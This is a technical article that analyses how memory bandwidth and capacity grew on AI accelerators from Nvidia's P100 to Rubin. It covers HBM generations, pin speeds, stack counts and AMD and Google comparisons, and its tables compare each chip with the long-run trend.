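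The K80 is a harder case because it had two processors, each with its own 384 wires and its own memory, which it could read at 240 GB/s. If the board counts as a single GPU with 480 GB/s, as it does for Del Sozzo and colleagues, the P100 was almost exactly on trend. But they also point out that only a relatively slow switch joined the two halves, and a program on one processor had to go through it to read the other's memory. The 480 GB/s figure is therefore fair for a job that divides neatly in two, but for other jobs the K80 was slower than the K40.

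The same question comes up with the more recent B200 and Rubin, which also contain two large processor dies each. Nvidia joined these dies with a very fast link inside one package, so software can treat them as one processor. That is a good reason to count each pair as a single chip and to leave the K80 out of the flagship series. But leaving it out makes the P100 look like a bigger step than it would to a customer who counted boards.

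In the MIT study, Del Sozzo and colleagues put the P100 at more than twice the bandwidth of the best earlier design. Their ratio is smaller than the 2.54 in the table because they compared the P100 with the M10, a board that carries four small processors, rather than with the M40.

### AMD's earlier start

AMD sold a processor with stacked memory before Nvidia did. Its Radeon R9 Fury X, a graphics card launched in June 2015, had four stacks of first-generation HBM. The card's memory interface was 4,096 wires wide, the same as the P100's, and ran at 1 Gbps per wire, for a total of 512 GB/s.

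The industry as a whole therefore made the change in two steps. The Fury X had 1.78 times the K40's bandwidth, and the P100 had 1.43 times the Fury X's. The first step was 1.2 years ahead of the same long trend, and the second was 0.7 years ahead. All of the extra width came with the Fury X, and the P100 ran the wires faster.

The Fury X was a poor substitute for a data-centre chip. AMD sold it to gamers, and it had only 4 GB of memory, a third of what the K40 had. It hardly changed what was available to a laboratory training neural networks in 2015, so the P100 is still the right product for judging what AI developers could buy. But the Fury X matters for judging how surprising the jump in bandwidth was, because a forecaster who knew about it in the summer of 2015 could see that the packaging worked, that the next generation of HBM would allow twice the pin speed, and that a data-centre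 chip with 700 GB/s or more was therefore likely soon.

### HBM4 doubles the width

The number of data wires per stack first changed ten years after the P100, when HBM4 doubled it. According to JEDEC's announcement, an HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires running at up to 8 Gbps each, for a total of about 2 TB/s. The number of independent channels also doubled, from 16 to 32. Designers had wanted more bandwidth from the limited space along a processor's edge, and doubling the wires in each stack provides it without faster signals.

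The doubling with HBM4 was a smaller change than the one in 2016. The packaging stayed basically the same, with stacks beside a processor on an interposer, and JEDEC kept the new interface compatible enough that one memory controller (the part of the processor that manages memory) can work with both HBM3 and HBM4. At the growth rate of Nvidia's flagships up to the B200, bandwidth doubles about every 2.5 years. Rubin came 1.8 years after the B200. If Nvidia had only doubled the number of wires, Rubin would have had 16 TB/s and been 0.7 years ahead of trend.

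Memory makers have also raised the pin speed well past the standard. According to TweakTown's *Samsung officially ships HBM4 ready for NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin AI chips*, Samsung's HBM4 runs at 11.7 Gbps. That is 1.22 times the 9.6 Gbps of the fastest HBM3E, and with the doubled width it gives 2.44 times the bandwidth per stack. Most of the increase comes from the width. The article gives a larger increase, 2.7 times, for a total of 3.3 TB/s. A stack with 2,048 wires would need 12.9 Gbps to reach that total, so the figure must refer to a higher top speed than the 11.7 Gbps Samsung quotes as standard. Micron's numbers are easier to reconcile. Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026) reports over 11 Gbps and over 2.8 TB/s per stack, 2.3 times the bandwidth of Micron's HBM3E.

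JEDEC has also been preparing a variant with fewer connections, called SPHBM4, which uses the same memory dies as HBM4 on a different base die. Having fewer connections lets a maker mount it on an ordinary package base without a silicon interposer, but each one will have to run faster to match HBM4's bandwidth. If SPHBM4 succeeds, some chips will move part of the way back towards the GDDR approach of fewer, faster wires.

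### Rubin's changing specification

Nvidia has kept Rubin's memory interface at 16,384 wires in every version of its plans for the 72-processor rack, so each revision of Rubin's official bandwidth came from a change in pin speed.

| Date of figure | Rubin's bandwidth (TB/s) | Implied pin speed (Gbps) | Ratio to B200's bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 | 6.3 | 1.63 |
| September 2025 | 20.5 | 10.0 | 2.56 |
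| January 2026 | 22 | 10.7 | 2.75 |
| October 2026 | 19.2 | 9.4 | 2.40 |
| *For comparison: the standard's maximum* | 16.4 | 8.0 | 2.05 |

Under the plan in the first row, Nvidia would have doubled the number of wires from the B200 and run each about a fifth slower than the B200's 7.8 Gbps. This repeats the 2016 pattern on a smaller scale. Rubin's pins would also have run below HBM4's maximum speed, as the P100's had run below HBM2's. Bandwidth would have risen by 63%, less than the B200's increase over its predecessor.

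The later increase, prompted by competition from AMD, depended on higher speeds per wire. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, report that Nvidia asked memory makers for pin speeds well above the standard. According to TweakTown, Nvidia first asked for 9 Gbps and later for 10 to 11 Gbps. At 9 Gbps, bandwidth would have been 18.4 TB/s, well above the March 2025 figure of 13 TB/s, so either Nvidia made the request after that date or it wanted a wide safety margin. TweakTown reported in its headline that Nvidia raised Rubin's bandwidth by 10% in January 2026. That is roughly the increase from the September 2025 figure of 20.5 TB/s. The increase from 13 TB/s was about 70%.

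Nvidia then lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth again. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) compared Nvidia's plans from June 2026 with its documents from October and found that the bandwidth of a module with two Rubin processors had fallen from 44 to 38.5 TB/s, the figure now in Nvidia's specification table. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reports a corresponding fall of about 13% in pin speed, from 10.75 to 9.375 Gbps. The new speed is still 17% above the HBM4 standard's maximum.

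The eight-processor server may be an exception to the rule that only the pin speed changed. Its memory capacity fell along with its bandwidth, from 2.3 to 2 TB according to ServerNews, and a lower pin speed would not reduce capacity. If each processor used seven of its eight stacks at the rack's 9.375 Gbps, the server would have 2.02 TB of memory and 134 TB/s of bandwidth. Both are close to Nvidia's new figures of 2 TB and 130 TB/s, which the company seems to round to two digits. This is a guess from arithmetic, and Nvidia may have some other arrangement. If it is right, the server's processors have a narrower memory interface than the rack's.

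### Why Nvidia lowered the figure

Nvidia told the technology site Wccftech that the earlier figures were preliminary design targets and that the new ones are what the system sustains in qualified volume production, as TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reports. The company added that outside benchmarks of Rubin had used the production specification all along, so their results remain valid.

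It is unclear why production fell short of the target, but the memory is the most obvious explanation. The best evidence for it is a forecast from February 2026, eight months before the cut. Chu and colleagues wrote that memory makers were struggling to meet Nvidia's demands and that the first Rubin systems would probably ship with closer to 20 TB/s. Their forecast was good, though slightly too high.

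Other evidence suggests that this explanation is wrong or incomplete. Samsung and Micron both advertise HBM4 that runs at over 11 Gbps, far above the 9.375 Gbps that Rubin now uses. Micron announced in March 2026 that it was making these stacks for Rubin in high volume, only weeks after Chu and colleagues had said it was effectively no longer in contention. Both accounts can be true, because an advertised speed doesn't show how many stacks reach it or whether they can sustain it for years inside a hot package.

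According to TecStudio, Nvidia also cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between processors, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s at the same time. NVLink does not depend on HBM, and its 17% cut was larger than the memory's 13%. The two cuts could have separate causes or a shared one, such as power, heat or the way Nvidia tests finished systems. PCWPlus notes that Nvidia has not said whether problems with making or supplying HBM4 led to the change.

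The cut did not affect the doubling of the interface width, because the number of wires was settled before Nvidia began changing the pin speed. A company can still adjust pin speed after the design is finished, and Nvidia raised it by 70% and then lowered it by 13% within twenty months. A forecaster who heard in early 2025 that HBM4 would have 2,048 wires per stack and that Rubin would have eight stacks could have been sure of the total width, but the bandwidth could still have ended up anywhere between 13 and 22 TB/s.

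### AMD's wider interface

AMD's HBM4 chip, the MI455X, reaches almost the same bandwidth as Nvidia's Rubin by using more data wires at a lower speed. Its twelve stacks have 24,576 data wires, so each wire has to carry only 6.4 Gbps, well within the HBM4 standard, to reach the 19.6 TB/s that AMD has announced. Rubin has eight stacks, and Wccftech gives this narrower interface as the reason Nvidia pushed for a higher speed per wire.

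That is almost the same pin speed as in Nvidia's plan of March 2025. Under that plan, AMD was going to have 50% more bandwidth because it had 50% more stacks. Nvidia could not add four stacks to a design that was already well advanced, so it turned to pin speed, the only factor in the formula it could still change.

| Change | Data wires | Pin speed (Gbps) | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| K40 to P100 | 384 → 4,096 (×10.7) | 6.0 → 1.4 (×0.24) | ×2.54 |
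| B200 to Rubin, plan of March 2025 | 8,192 → 16,384 (×2) | 7.8 → 6.3 (×0.81) | ×1.63 |
| B200 to Rubin, current | 8,192 → 16,384 (×2) | 7.8 → 9.4 (×1.20) | ×2.40 |
| AMD MI355X to MI455X | 8,192 → 24,576 (×3) | 7.8 → 6.4 (×0.82) | ×2.45 |

In three of the four rows, each wire got slower as the number of wires increased. The exception is Rubin as Nvidia now sells it, where each wire got faster, so bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.4 rather than 2. AMD tripled the number of wires and Nvidia doubled it, but their bandwidth gains were almost the same. After the October cut, the MI455X's specified bandwidth is also about 2% higher than Rubin's.

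## Pin speed and number of stacks: the gains from HBM2 to HBM3E

Every memory stack from HBM2 to HBM3E had 1,024 data wires, so between the P100 and Rubin, Nvidia could raise bandwidth only by running the wires faster or attaching more stacks. From the V100 of 2017 to the B200 of 2024, pin speed rose 4.4-fold and the number of stacks doubled, which raised bandwidth 8.9-fold.

With the width per stack fixed, the formula for bandwidth shrinks to stacks × 128 × pin speed, since 1,024 ÷ 8 is 128.

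| Part | Stacks in use | Pin speed (Gbps) | Stacks × 128 × pin speed (GB/s) | Published bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 1.755 | 899 | 900 |
| A100 40 GB | 5 | 2.43 | 1,555 | 1,555 |
| A100 80 GB | 5 | 3.19 | 2,042 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 5 | 5.23 | 3,347 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 6 | 6.25 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 8 | 7.81 | 7,997 | 8,000 |

*Products are own calculations.*

The first two pin speeds come from memory clock rates that Nvidia (2020) published with the A100. Each wire carries two bits per clock cycle, so 1,215 MHz means 2.43 Gbps. The H100's speed comes from Smith's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (2024). The other three are calculated from the bandwidth, so their products necessarily match it. Smith lists a round 8 Gbps for the B200, which would give 8,192 GB/s, slightly more than Nvidia advertises.

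### How much each factor contributed

Total bandwidth is the number of stacks multiplied by the bandwidth of each stack, so each factor's share of a gain depends on which is counted first. Between the V100 and the first A100, Nvidia added a fifth stack and raised pin speed by 38%. The extra stack accounts for 225 GB/s, or 34% of the gain, if it is counted first, but 311 GB/s, or 47%, if the faster pins are counted first.

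Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters. The total gain is ln(1.73) = 0.547. The extra stack contributes ln(1.25) = 0.223, or 41% of the total, and the faster wires contribute the other 59%.

| Launch | Bandwidth ratio | Ratio from stacks | Ratio from pin speed | Share from stacks | Share from pin speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 40 GB | 1.73 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 41% | 59% |
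| A100 40 GB to 80 GB | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0% | 100% |
| A100 80 GB to H100 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0% | 100% |
| H100 to H200 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 51% | 49% |
| H200 to B200 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 56% | 44% |
| *V100 to B200* | 8.89 | 2.00 | 4.44 | 32% | 68% |

*Own calculations.*

From the V100 to the H100, most of the growth in memory bandwidth came from faster pins. From the H100 to the B200, slightly more than half came from additional stacks, which helps explain why bandwidth growth seems to have sped up recently. Bandwidth grew by 31% a year in the first period and 55% a year in the second. Annual growth in pin speed fell from 25% to 22%, while annual growth in the number of stacks rose from 5% to 26% (own calculations).

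The second period covers only two years, so these rates are rough. Pin speed also grows steadily only when measured over several years. It rose by 38% in the three years before the first A100 and then by 31% in six months. Still, it looks like the more dependable source of bandwidth growth. Extra stacks, and then HBM4's wider interface, added to that growth at particular launches. Rubin has the same eight stacks as the B200, so the number of stacks had stopped growing by the time the interface width doubled.

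### What makes a wire faster

Each bit occupies a wire for about 0.57 nanoseconds on the V100 and about 0.13 nanoseconds on the B200 (own calculation, 1 ÷ pin speed). The receiving circuit has to read each bit before the next one arrives, so small errors in timing or voltage matter more as the speed rises.

HBM3 made the largest change to the signalling. Murdock (2022), in *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3*, lists a new clocking architecture, which governs when the receiver reads each bit, and a lower-power interface among its differences from HBM2E. According to Tom's Hardware's *HBM3 Spec Reaches 819 GBps of Bandwidth and 64GB of Capacity* (2022), HBM3's signals swing by 0.4 volts, while the memory runs at 1.1 volts. A smaller swing takes less energy per bit, so the memory can send more bits for the same power.

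Faster pins raise bandwidth only if the memory cells behind them can supply data quickly enough. HBM3 therefore has more banks (sections of memory that can work at the same time) and twice as many independent channels. Nvidia had to redesign the processor's side to match. In its slides for the 2022 Hot Chips conference, it attributed the H100's gain to a "dramatic improvement in HBM frequency" and described a new memory controller that handles the doubled number of channels.

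Power is another constraint, because current for the upper dies in a stack passes through all the dies below, and some voltage is lost on the way. Patel and colleagues report that for HBM3E, SK Hynix fitted almost six times as many vertical power connections as before and cut the voltage loss on one supply by up to 75%. They see this power network, along with reaching the promised speed without overheating, as a main difference between memory makers.

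The H100's new processor brought no gain in bandwidth when paired with older memory. Nvidia designed the processor to work with either HBM3 or the older HBM2E, and sold a plug-in card that used HBM2E. It listed that card at 2,000 GB/s, about the same as the A100 of 2020. The card also had half the power limit of the full H100, 350 watts instead of 700, but this probably made little difference to bandwidth, because the memory ran at about 3.1 Gbps per wire (own calculation), close to the limit of HBM2E.

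### HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E

The first processor to use a new memory standard often runs below the standard's top speed.

| Generation | Date | Top pin speed (Gbps) | First Nvidia part | Lag | Speed of that part (Gbps) | Share of top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | Feb 2020 | 3.2 | A100 80 GB, Nov 2020 | 9 months | 3.19 | 100% |
| HBM3 | Jan 2022 | 6.4 | H100, Mar 2022 | 2 months | 5.23 | 82% |
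| HBM3E | 2023 | 9.8 | H200, Nov 2023 | under a year | 6.25 | 64% |

*Lags run to the part's announcement. Lags and shares are own calculations.*

HBM2E is the informal name for a late update to the HBM2 standard. Smith (2020), in *NVIDIA Announces A100 80GB*, reports that the update set the pin speed limit at 3.2 Gbps in February 2020, and that memory makers doubled the capacity of each die at about the same time. Other sources put HBM2E's top speed at 3.6 Gbps or slightly more, which may reflect the makers' fastest products. The A100 ran at just under 90% of 3.6 Gbps.

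The original A100 came out three months after the update but used ordinary HBM2, because Samsung and SK Hynix only began mass production of HBM2E during 2020. Nvidia then released the 80 GB version with the same processor, clock speed and 400-watt power limit. Smith considers the extra bandwidth largely an accident of manufacturing schedules. Smith calculates a 25% increase from rounded figures, but the exact numbers in Nvidia's *A100 datasheet* give 31%.

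Nvidia could do this without redesigning the processor because the number of wires had not changed and the existing memory controllers could run at the higher speed. Memory makers improve their stacks on their own schedule, so a refresh lets a chip company sell better memory without waiting for its next processor.

HBM3 brought the largest single increase in permitted speed. The standard that JEDEC published in January 2022 doubled the limit to 6.4 Gbps per wire, or 819 GB/s per stack. Nvidia announced the H100 two months later, so it must have designed the chip while the standard was still being prepared. Nvidia's technical paper at launch listed a bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, subject to change, and the finished product had 3,350 GB/s, an increase from 4.7 to 5.2 Gbps per wire. The finished H100 was 0.7 years ahead of the earlier trend, but at the launch figure it would have been only about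 a quarter of a year ahead (own calculations).

The H200 then used most of the remaining pin speed that HBM3 allows. Nvidia (2023) called it the first GPU with HBM3E, yet its pins run at 6.25 Gbps, which is below the limit of plain HBM3. JEDEC's one-step doubling of pin speed therefore reached Nvidia's customers in two steps, a factor of 1.64 with the H100 and a further factor of 1.19 with the H200 twenty months later.

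HBM3E is harder to date precisely, but Ma and Patterson place its introduction in 2023. They give its top speed as 9.8 Gbps, while Smith wrote in 2024 that makers had designed it for 9.2 Gbps or better. The B200 runs it at 7.8 Gbps, about 80% of Ma and Patterson's figure. Smith notes that Nvidia often chooses conservative memory speeds for its server chips. Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI355X, both from 2025, also run it at 7.8 Gbps, so all three flagships were still well below HBM3E's top speed when HBM4 replaced it.

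HBM2 followed the same course over a longer period. Nvidia's chips didn't reach the revised standard's limit of 2.4 Gbps until the first A100, four years after the P100. Anyone who assumed that each new standard would bring its full speed at once would have forecast larger, less frequent steps than Nvidia delivered. Rubin is the exception, since its pins already run above HBM4's limit.

Nvidia's comparisons make this growth look less smooth than it was. The company described the H100's memory as twice as fast as the A100's and as its greatest generational leap in bandwidth, but its baseline was the original A100. At launch, the H100 had 47% more bandwidth than the 80 GB A100, which was already on sale (own calculation: 3,000 ÷ 2,039). Nvidia likewise advertised the H200 as having 2.4 times the A100's bandwidth, but it had 1.43 times the bandwidth of the H100, which Nvidia was selling at the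 time.

### The stack Nvidia left switched off

The A100's processor has connections for six stacks, and Nvidia put six in the package but switched one off in every unit it sold. Smith explains that Nvidia did this to improve yield, the share of manufactured units that work well enough to sell.

Suppose each stack, including its connection, has a 95% chance of working. All six stacks would then work in 74% of packages, and at least five would work in 97% (own calculation). A maker that promises five can sell nearly everything it assembles, but it gives up a sixth of the bandwidth.

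With all six stacks, the original A100 would have had 1,866 GB/s of memory bandwidth and been almost exactly on the earlier trend. Using only five put it 0.8 years behind, a large shift compared with how far Nvidia's flagships usually are from their trend (own calculations).

The H100 had the same arrangement, with a full chip that supports six stacks and a product that uses five (Nvidia, 2022). Nvidia sold it with 80 GB, which matches five stacks of 16 GB rather than the six that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen AI GPU revealed* lists. The H200 must use all six stacks, because Nvidia lists 141 GB and five stacks of 24 GB would hold only 120 GB.

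About half of the H200's gain thus came from a connection that had been on the processor since 2022. Anyone reading Nvidia's documents in March of that year could have predicted the size of the increase, though the date would have been hard to predict. Multiplying the bandwidth of an HBM3 stack at full speed by six gives 4,915 GB/s, and the H200 has 4,800 GB/s.

### How the B200 made room for eight

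A chip factory can print only a limited area in one exposure. The H100's processor, at 814 square millimetres, was already close to that limit, so Nvidia could not lengthen the processor's edges to fit more memory beside it. For the B200, Nvidia joined two dies instead. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, examined a B200 from a commercial server and found two dies of nearly the maximum size and eight SK Hynix memory stacks (*NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, 2025).

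Two dies have twice as much edge as one, so they could in principle have carried twelve stacks, six on each as in the H200, but Nvidia put four on each. Tom's Hardware points out that each connection needs a memory controller on the processor, so fewer connections per die leave more area for arithmetic. With four stacks, each B200 die has 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, less than the 4,800 GB/s of the H200's single die. The gain over the H200 came from the second die, which more than made up for having fewer stacks on each (own calculation: 2 dies × 0.67 the stacks per die × 1.25 the pin speed = 1.67).

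The link that lets software treat the two dies as one processor carries 10 TB/s, which Smith takes to mean 5 TB/s in each direction. The stacks on the other die's side can supply only 4 TB/s, so the link should not slow reads from them.

With six stacks at the same pin speed, the B200 would have had 6,000 GB/s and been about half a year ahead of trend instead of 1.7 years (own calculation). Most of its lead therefore came from a packaging decision, the use of more stacks. TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026) describes a clear rise in the number of stacks per chip at AMD and Google as well as Nvidia.

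### What limits the number of stacks

AMD's MI455X has twelve stacks, so eight is not a hard limit. But each added stack makes the package harder to build, because a bigger package needs dense wiring over a larger area. For the B200, TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's processors, used a package with silicon bridges. These small pieces of silicon sit where dies need to connect, so the package doesn't need one continuous silicon sheet under everything.

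Large packages also warp. Silicon and the material beneath it expand by different amounts as they heat up, which bends the package and strains the tiny joints that hold it together. The ends move further in a longer package. Patel and colleagues report a similar problem inside the stacks, where thinner memory dies are more likely to warp or break during assembly.

More stacks also produce more heat. Ma and Patterson estimate that one HBM4 stack running at 6.4 Gbps uses roughly 40 watts. At that rate, eight stacks would use 320 watts, nearly half of an H100's power limit, and twelve would use 480 (own calculations). The power limit of Nvidia's chips has risen from 400 watts for the A100 to 1,000 for the B200, and Nvidia lists up to 1,400 for the B300. DRAM does not tolerate high temperatures well. According to Patel and colleagues, faulty HBM is the most common cause of GPU failures in large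 data centres, so every extra stack adds another part that is relatively likely to fail.

Taller stacks avoid the shortage of space along the edge but don't raise bandwidth. A stack with twelve memory dies has the same number of data wires as one with eight, so the B300's taller stacks gave it no more bandwidth than the B200.

### Plans for faster memory

The generation after HBM4 is HBM4E. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia planned to use it in Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, with 1,024 GB per processor. Ma and Patterson put the largest possible HBM4 stack at 64 GB. If HBM4E stacks are no larger, Rubin Ultra would need sixteen of them, twice as many as Rubin, and would have 38.4 TB/s even at Rubin's pin speed (own calculation). Both figures are inferences from the planned capacity, which Nvidia could change as it changed Rubin's bandwidth.

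Nvidia has also designed its own base die for HBM stacks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* reported in August 2026 that the company promises up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E. The design also reduces the processor area used for memory circuitry, which could ease the trade-off Nvidia faced with the B200. For now, Nvidia offers it only to companies building custom chips that work with Nvidia's systems. An extra 30% would equal about eleven months of growth at the flagships' long-run rate (own calculation), so it would be an ordinary step even if it arrived all at once.

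A more radical idea is to put memory on top of the processor instead of beside it. Connections could then cover the whole surface of the die, so the length of its edges would no longer limit bandwidth. Ma and Patterson list this among their research directions and distinguish two versions. The first moves some of the computing into the base die of an ordinary HBM stack. This would cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three but leave bandwidth unchanged, because the interface stays the same. The second is a fully custom design, which could have a wider and denser interface and therefore more bandwidth. Both would be harder to cool, since stacked chips have less surface for heat to escape through. Ma and Patterson suggest compensating by running the processor at a lower clock speed and voltage, which would slow decoding only slightly because memory is the limit there.

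## Memory capacity: plateaus and jumps on a different schedule

A taller memory stack holds more data but has no more wires, and faster wires add bandwidth but no capacity, so the two can grow at different times. For a chip with HBM:

capacity = number of stacks × dies per stack × capacity per die

The P100 had four stacks of four 1 GB dies, for a total of 16 GB. Rubin has eight stacks of twelve 3 GB dies, or 288 GB.

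### Why capacity rises in large steps

Each of these three factors can change only in large steps. A package holds a whole number of stacks, and Nvidia has used four, five, six and eight. The HBM4 standard allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 dies. Makers add four at a time because it takes four dies to cover all of the stack's channels. The largest HBM dies held 1 GB in 2016, and according to Ma and Patterson the limit has since risen to 2, then 3, then 4 GB.

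Moving from Rubin's memory configuration to sixteen dies per stack would increase memory capacity by a third, as would moving to 4 GB per die. Either increase equals a little over a year of growth at the long-run rate for Nvidia's top chips (own calculation). Pin speed, by contrast, can change by a few per cent.

The capacity Nvidia sells is sometimes a few per cent below the product of the three factors. The H200 has six stacks of 24 GB, or 144 GB, but Nvidia lists 141. Listings for the B200 range from 180 to 192 GB and for the B300 from 270 to 288, probably because Nvidia reserves some memory to replace faulty cells. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the full 192 GB for the B200 but the reduced 270 GB for the B300, so their figures show a rise of 41% instead of 50%.

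The next table uses the full figures for both. It scores capacity the same way as bandwidth, with the earlier trend running from the C870 to the last chip that set a capacity record. The last column gives the time a chip takes to read its whole memory once at peak bandwidth.

| Part | Announced | Stacks × dies × GB per die | Capacity (GB) | Ratio to previous part | Years ahead of earlier trend | Time to read it all (ms) |
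|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 | June 2007 | – | 1.5 | – | – | 20 |
| K40 | Nov 2013 | – | 12 | 8.00 | – | 42 |
| M40 | Nov 2015 | – | 24 | 2.00 | +0.1 | 83 |
| P100 | Apr 2016 | 4 × 4 × 1 | 16 | 0.67 | −1.6 | 22 |
| V100 16 GB | May 2017 | 4 × 4 × 1 | 16 | 1.00 | −2.7 | 18 |
| V100 32 GB | Mar 2018 | 4 × 8 × 1 | 32 | 2.00 | −1.5 | 36 |
| A100 40 GB | May 2020 | 5 × 8 × 1 | 40 | 1.25 | −1.4 | 26 |
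| A100 80 GB | Nov 2020 | 5 × 8 × 2 | 80 | 2.00 | +2.2 | 39 |
| H100 | Mar 2022 | 5 × 8 × 2 | 80 | 1.00 | −1.3 | 24 |
| H200 | Nov 2023 | 6 × 8 × 3 | 141 | 1.76 | −1.1 | 29 |
| B200 | Mar 2024 | 8 × 8 × 3 | 192 | 1.36 | +0.8 | 24 |
| B300 | Mar 2025 | 8 × 12 × 3 | 288 | 1.50 | +0.4 | 36 |
| Rubin | Jan 2026 | 8 × 12 × 3 | 288 | 1.00 | −0.8 | 15 |

*Ratios, scores and times are own calculations.*

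The 80 GB A100, which came six months after the original A100 and had twice its capacity, was the furthest ahead of the capacity trend. It was 2.2 years ahead, about as far as the P100 was in bandwidth. To be ten years ahead, it would have needed about 580 GB, twice what Rubin has. Even against the slower trend between the M40 and the first A100, when capacity grew by 12% a year, the 80 GB version was only 5.6 years ahead (own calculations).

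Most of the other scores are negative because capacity stayed flat for long periods. The flagships stayed at 80 GB for three years, from November 2020 until the H200. Even the H200's 76% increase did not make up for those years without growth. The data of Del Sozzo and colleagues also include a 94 GB version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in 2023. Including it here would shorten the plateau and cut the H200's increase to 50%.

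### Capacity and the switch to HBM

The 2016 switch to stacked memory did not increase capacity at first. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the P100's 16 GB with the 32 GB of the M10, the largest GDDR product of the previous design family. The M40's 24 GB is a fairer baseline, because each of the M10's four processors had only 8 GB. Among these cards, only the older K40, with 12 GB, had less memory than the P100.

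By Ma and Patterson's figures, an HBM2 stack could hold up to 8 GB, so the P100's four stacks could have given it 32 GB. Nvidia instead used stacks half as tall, for a total of 16 GB, and did not sell chips with the taller stacks until 2018. Its HBM chips did not exceed the M10's memory capacity until 2020.

GDDR has remained competitive on capacity. The largest GDDR card in the MIT data has 96 GB, more than the original H100, but less than half the H100's bandwidth.

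Later chips have also used stacks smaller than the largest the standard permits. Each of Rubin's eight stacks holds 36 GB, little more than half of HBM4's 64 GB maximum. Full-size stacks would give the chip 512 GB. Rubin's capacity therefore stayed flat because of what memory makers could supply and what Nvidia chose to buy.

### Do bandwidth and capacity take turns?

Nvidia raised memory bandwidth and capacity together in about half of these chips, namely both A100s, the H200 and the B200. The H100 and Rubin raised bandwidth while capacity stayed flat. The B300 raised capacity but not bandwidth, as did the 32 GB V100, which had twice the memory of the original V100.

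The time needed to read a chip's whole memory rises when capacity grows faster than bandwidth and falls when bandwidth grows faster. Over nine launches from the V100 to Rubin, it alternated, falling with each new processor design and rising with each refresh of an existing one.

A new processor can have faster memory controllers or connections for more stacks, both of which raise bandwidth. A refresh mostly keeps the existing connections, so the easiest improvement is to add capacity with taller stacks or denser dies. The alternation between bandwidth and capacity gains thus follows from Nvidia's habit of releasing a design and then refreshing it, and it would stop if Nvidia skipped a refresh.

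AMD and Google do not show the same alternation. The ratios below are own calculations from the makers' published figures.

| Launch | Capacity (GB) | Capacity ratio | Bandwidth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI60 to MI100 | 32 → 32 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| AMD MI100 to MI250X | 32 → 128 | 4.00 | 2.67 |
| AMD MI250X to MI300X | 128 → 192 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI300X to MI325X | 192 → 256 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
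| AMD MI325X to MI355X | 256 → 288 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| AMD MI355X to MI455X | 288 → 432 | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| Google TPU v3 to v4 | 32 → 32 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Google TPU v4 to v5p | 32 → 95 | 2.97 | 2.30 |
| Google TPU v5p to Ironwood | 95 → 192 | 2.02 | 2.67 |

Seven of the nine launches raised both capacity and bandwidth, and none left bandwidth flat. Capacity did grow faster than bandwidth in the MI325X, a refresh of the MI300X, but one case is weak evidence. AMD's MI250X broke the pattern completely. It was a new design with twice as many memory stacks as the MI100 and twice as much memory in each, so it had the largest increases in both capacity and bandwidth of any AMD chip in the table.

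The MI250X also has the largest capacity ratio of any launch here except the K40's, which covered more than six years. As with bandwidth, its score depends almost entirely on the starting point. It is 5.8 years ahead of AMD's trend since 2017 when measured from the MI100, but 0.2 years behind when measured from the MI60, which reached the same 32 GB two years before the MI100 (own calculations).

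### The long-run rate and slower DRAM

Since 2007, capacity and bandwidth have grown at almost the same average rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that capacity rose by 23.4% a year across all 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs and by 29.8% a year among the top ones, both within a percentage point of the corresponding rates for bandwidth. Among HBM products alone, capacity grew faster than bandwidth, at 31.8% a year against 26.8%, partly because the first of those products had so little capacity.

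The line through the top chips has an R² of 0.96 for capacity. With one chip a year, that means chips typically fall about 1.1 years from the line, compared with 0.8 years for bandwidth (own calculation). Capacity has grown slightly less evenly than bandwidth.

Nvidia may find the capacity trend hard to maintain because the capacity of individual DRAM dies is growing more slowly. Ma and Patterson point out that 8-gigabit (1 GB) dies first appeared in 2014 and that quadrupling that capacity will take more than ten years, while earlier fourfold increases took three to six years. Annual growth has therefore fallen from between 26% and 59% to less than 15% (own calculation).

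From the P100 to Rubin, the memory capacity of Nvidia's GPUs rose 18-fold, while capacity per die tripled. Nvidia made up the difference by using more dies per GPU. The number rose from 16 to 96, with three times as many dies in each stack and twice as many stacks.

If capacity per die grows by 15% a year from now on, the number of dies per processor would have to rise by about 13% a year to keep total capacity growing at 29.8%. At that pace, Nvidia would need more than 128 dies per processor within two and a half years of Rubin (own calculations), and 128 is the most that eight HBM4 stacks can hold. After that it would have to add stacks, unless a later standard allows taller ones. Extra stacks bring extra wires, so future increases in capacity may coincide with increases in bandwidth more often than they have so far.

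### Rubin Ultra

Nvidia planned to give Rubin Ultra 1 TB of memory, which would have been the company's largest jump in capacity since it switched to HBM. That is 3.6 times Rubin's capacity, but Rubin Ultra was also to have four processor dies instead of two, so capacity per die would have risen only 1.8-fold (own calculation).

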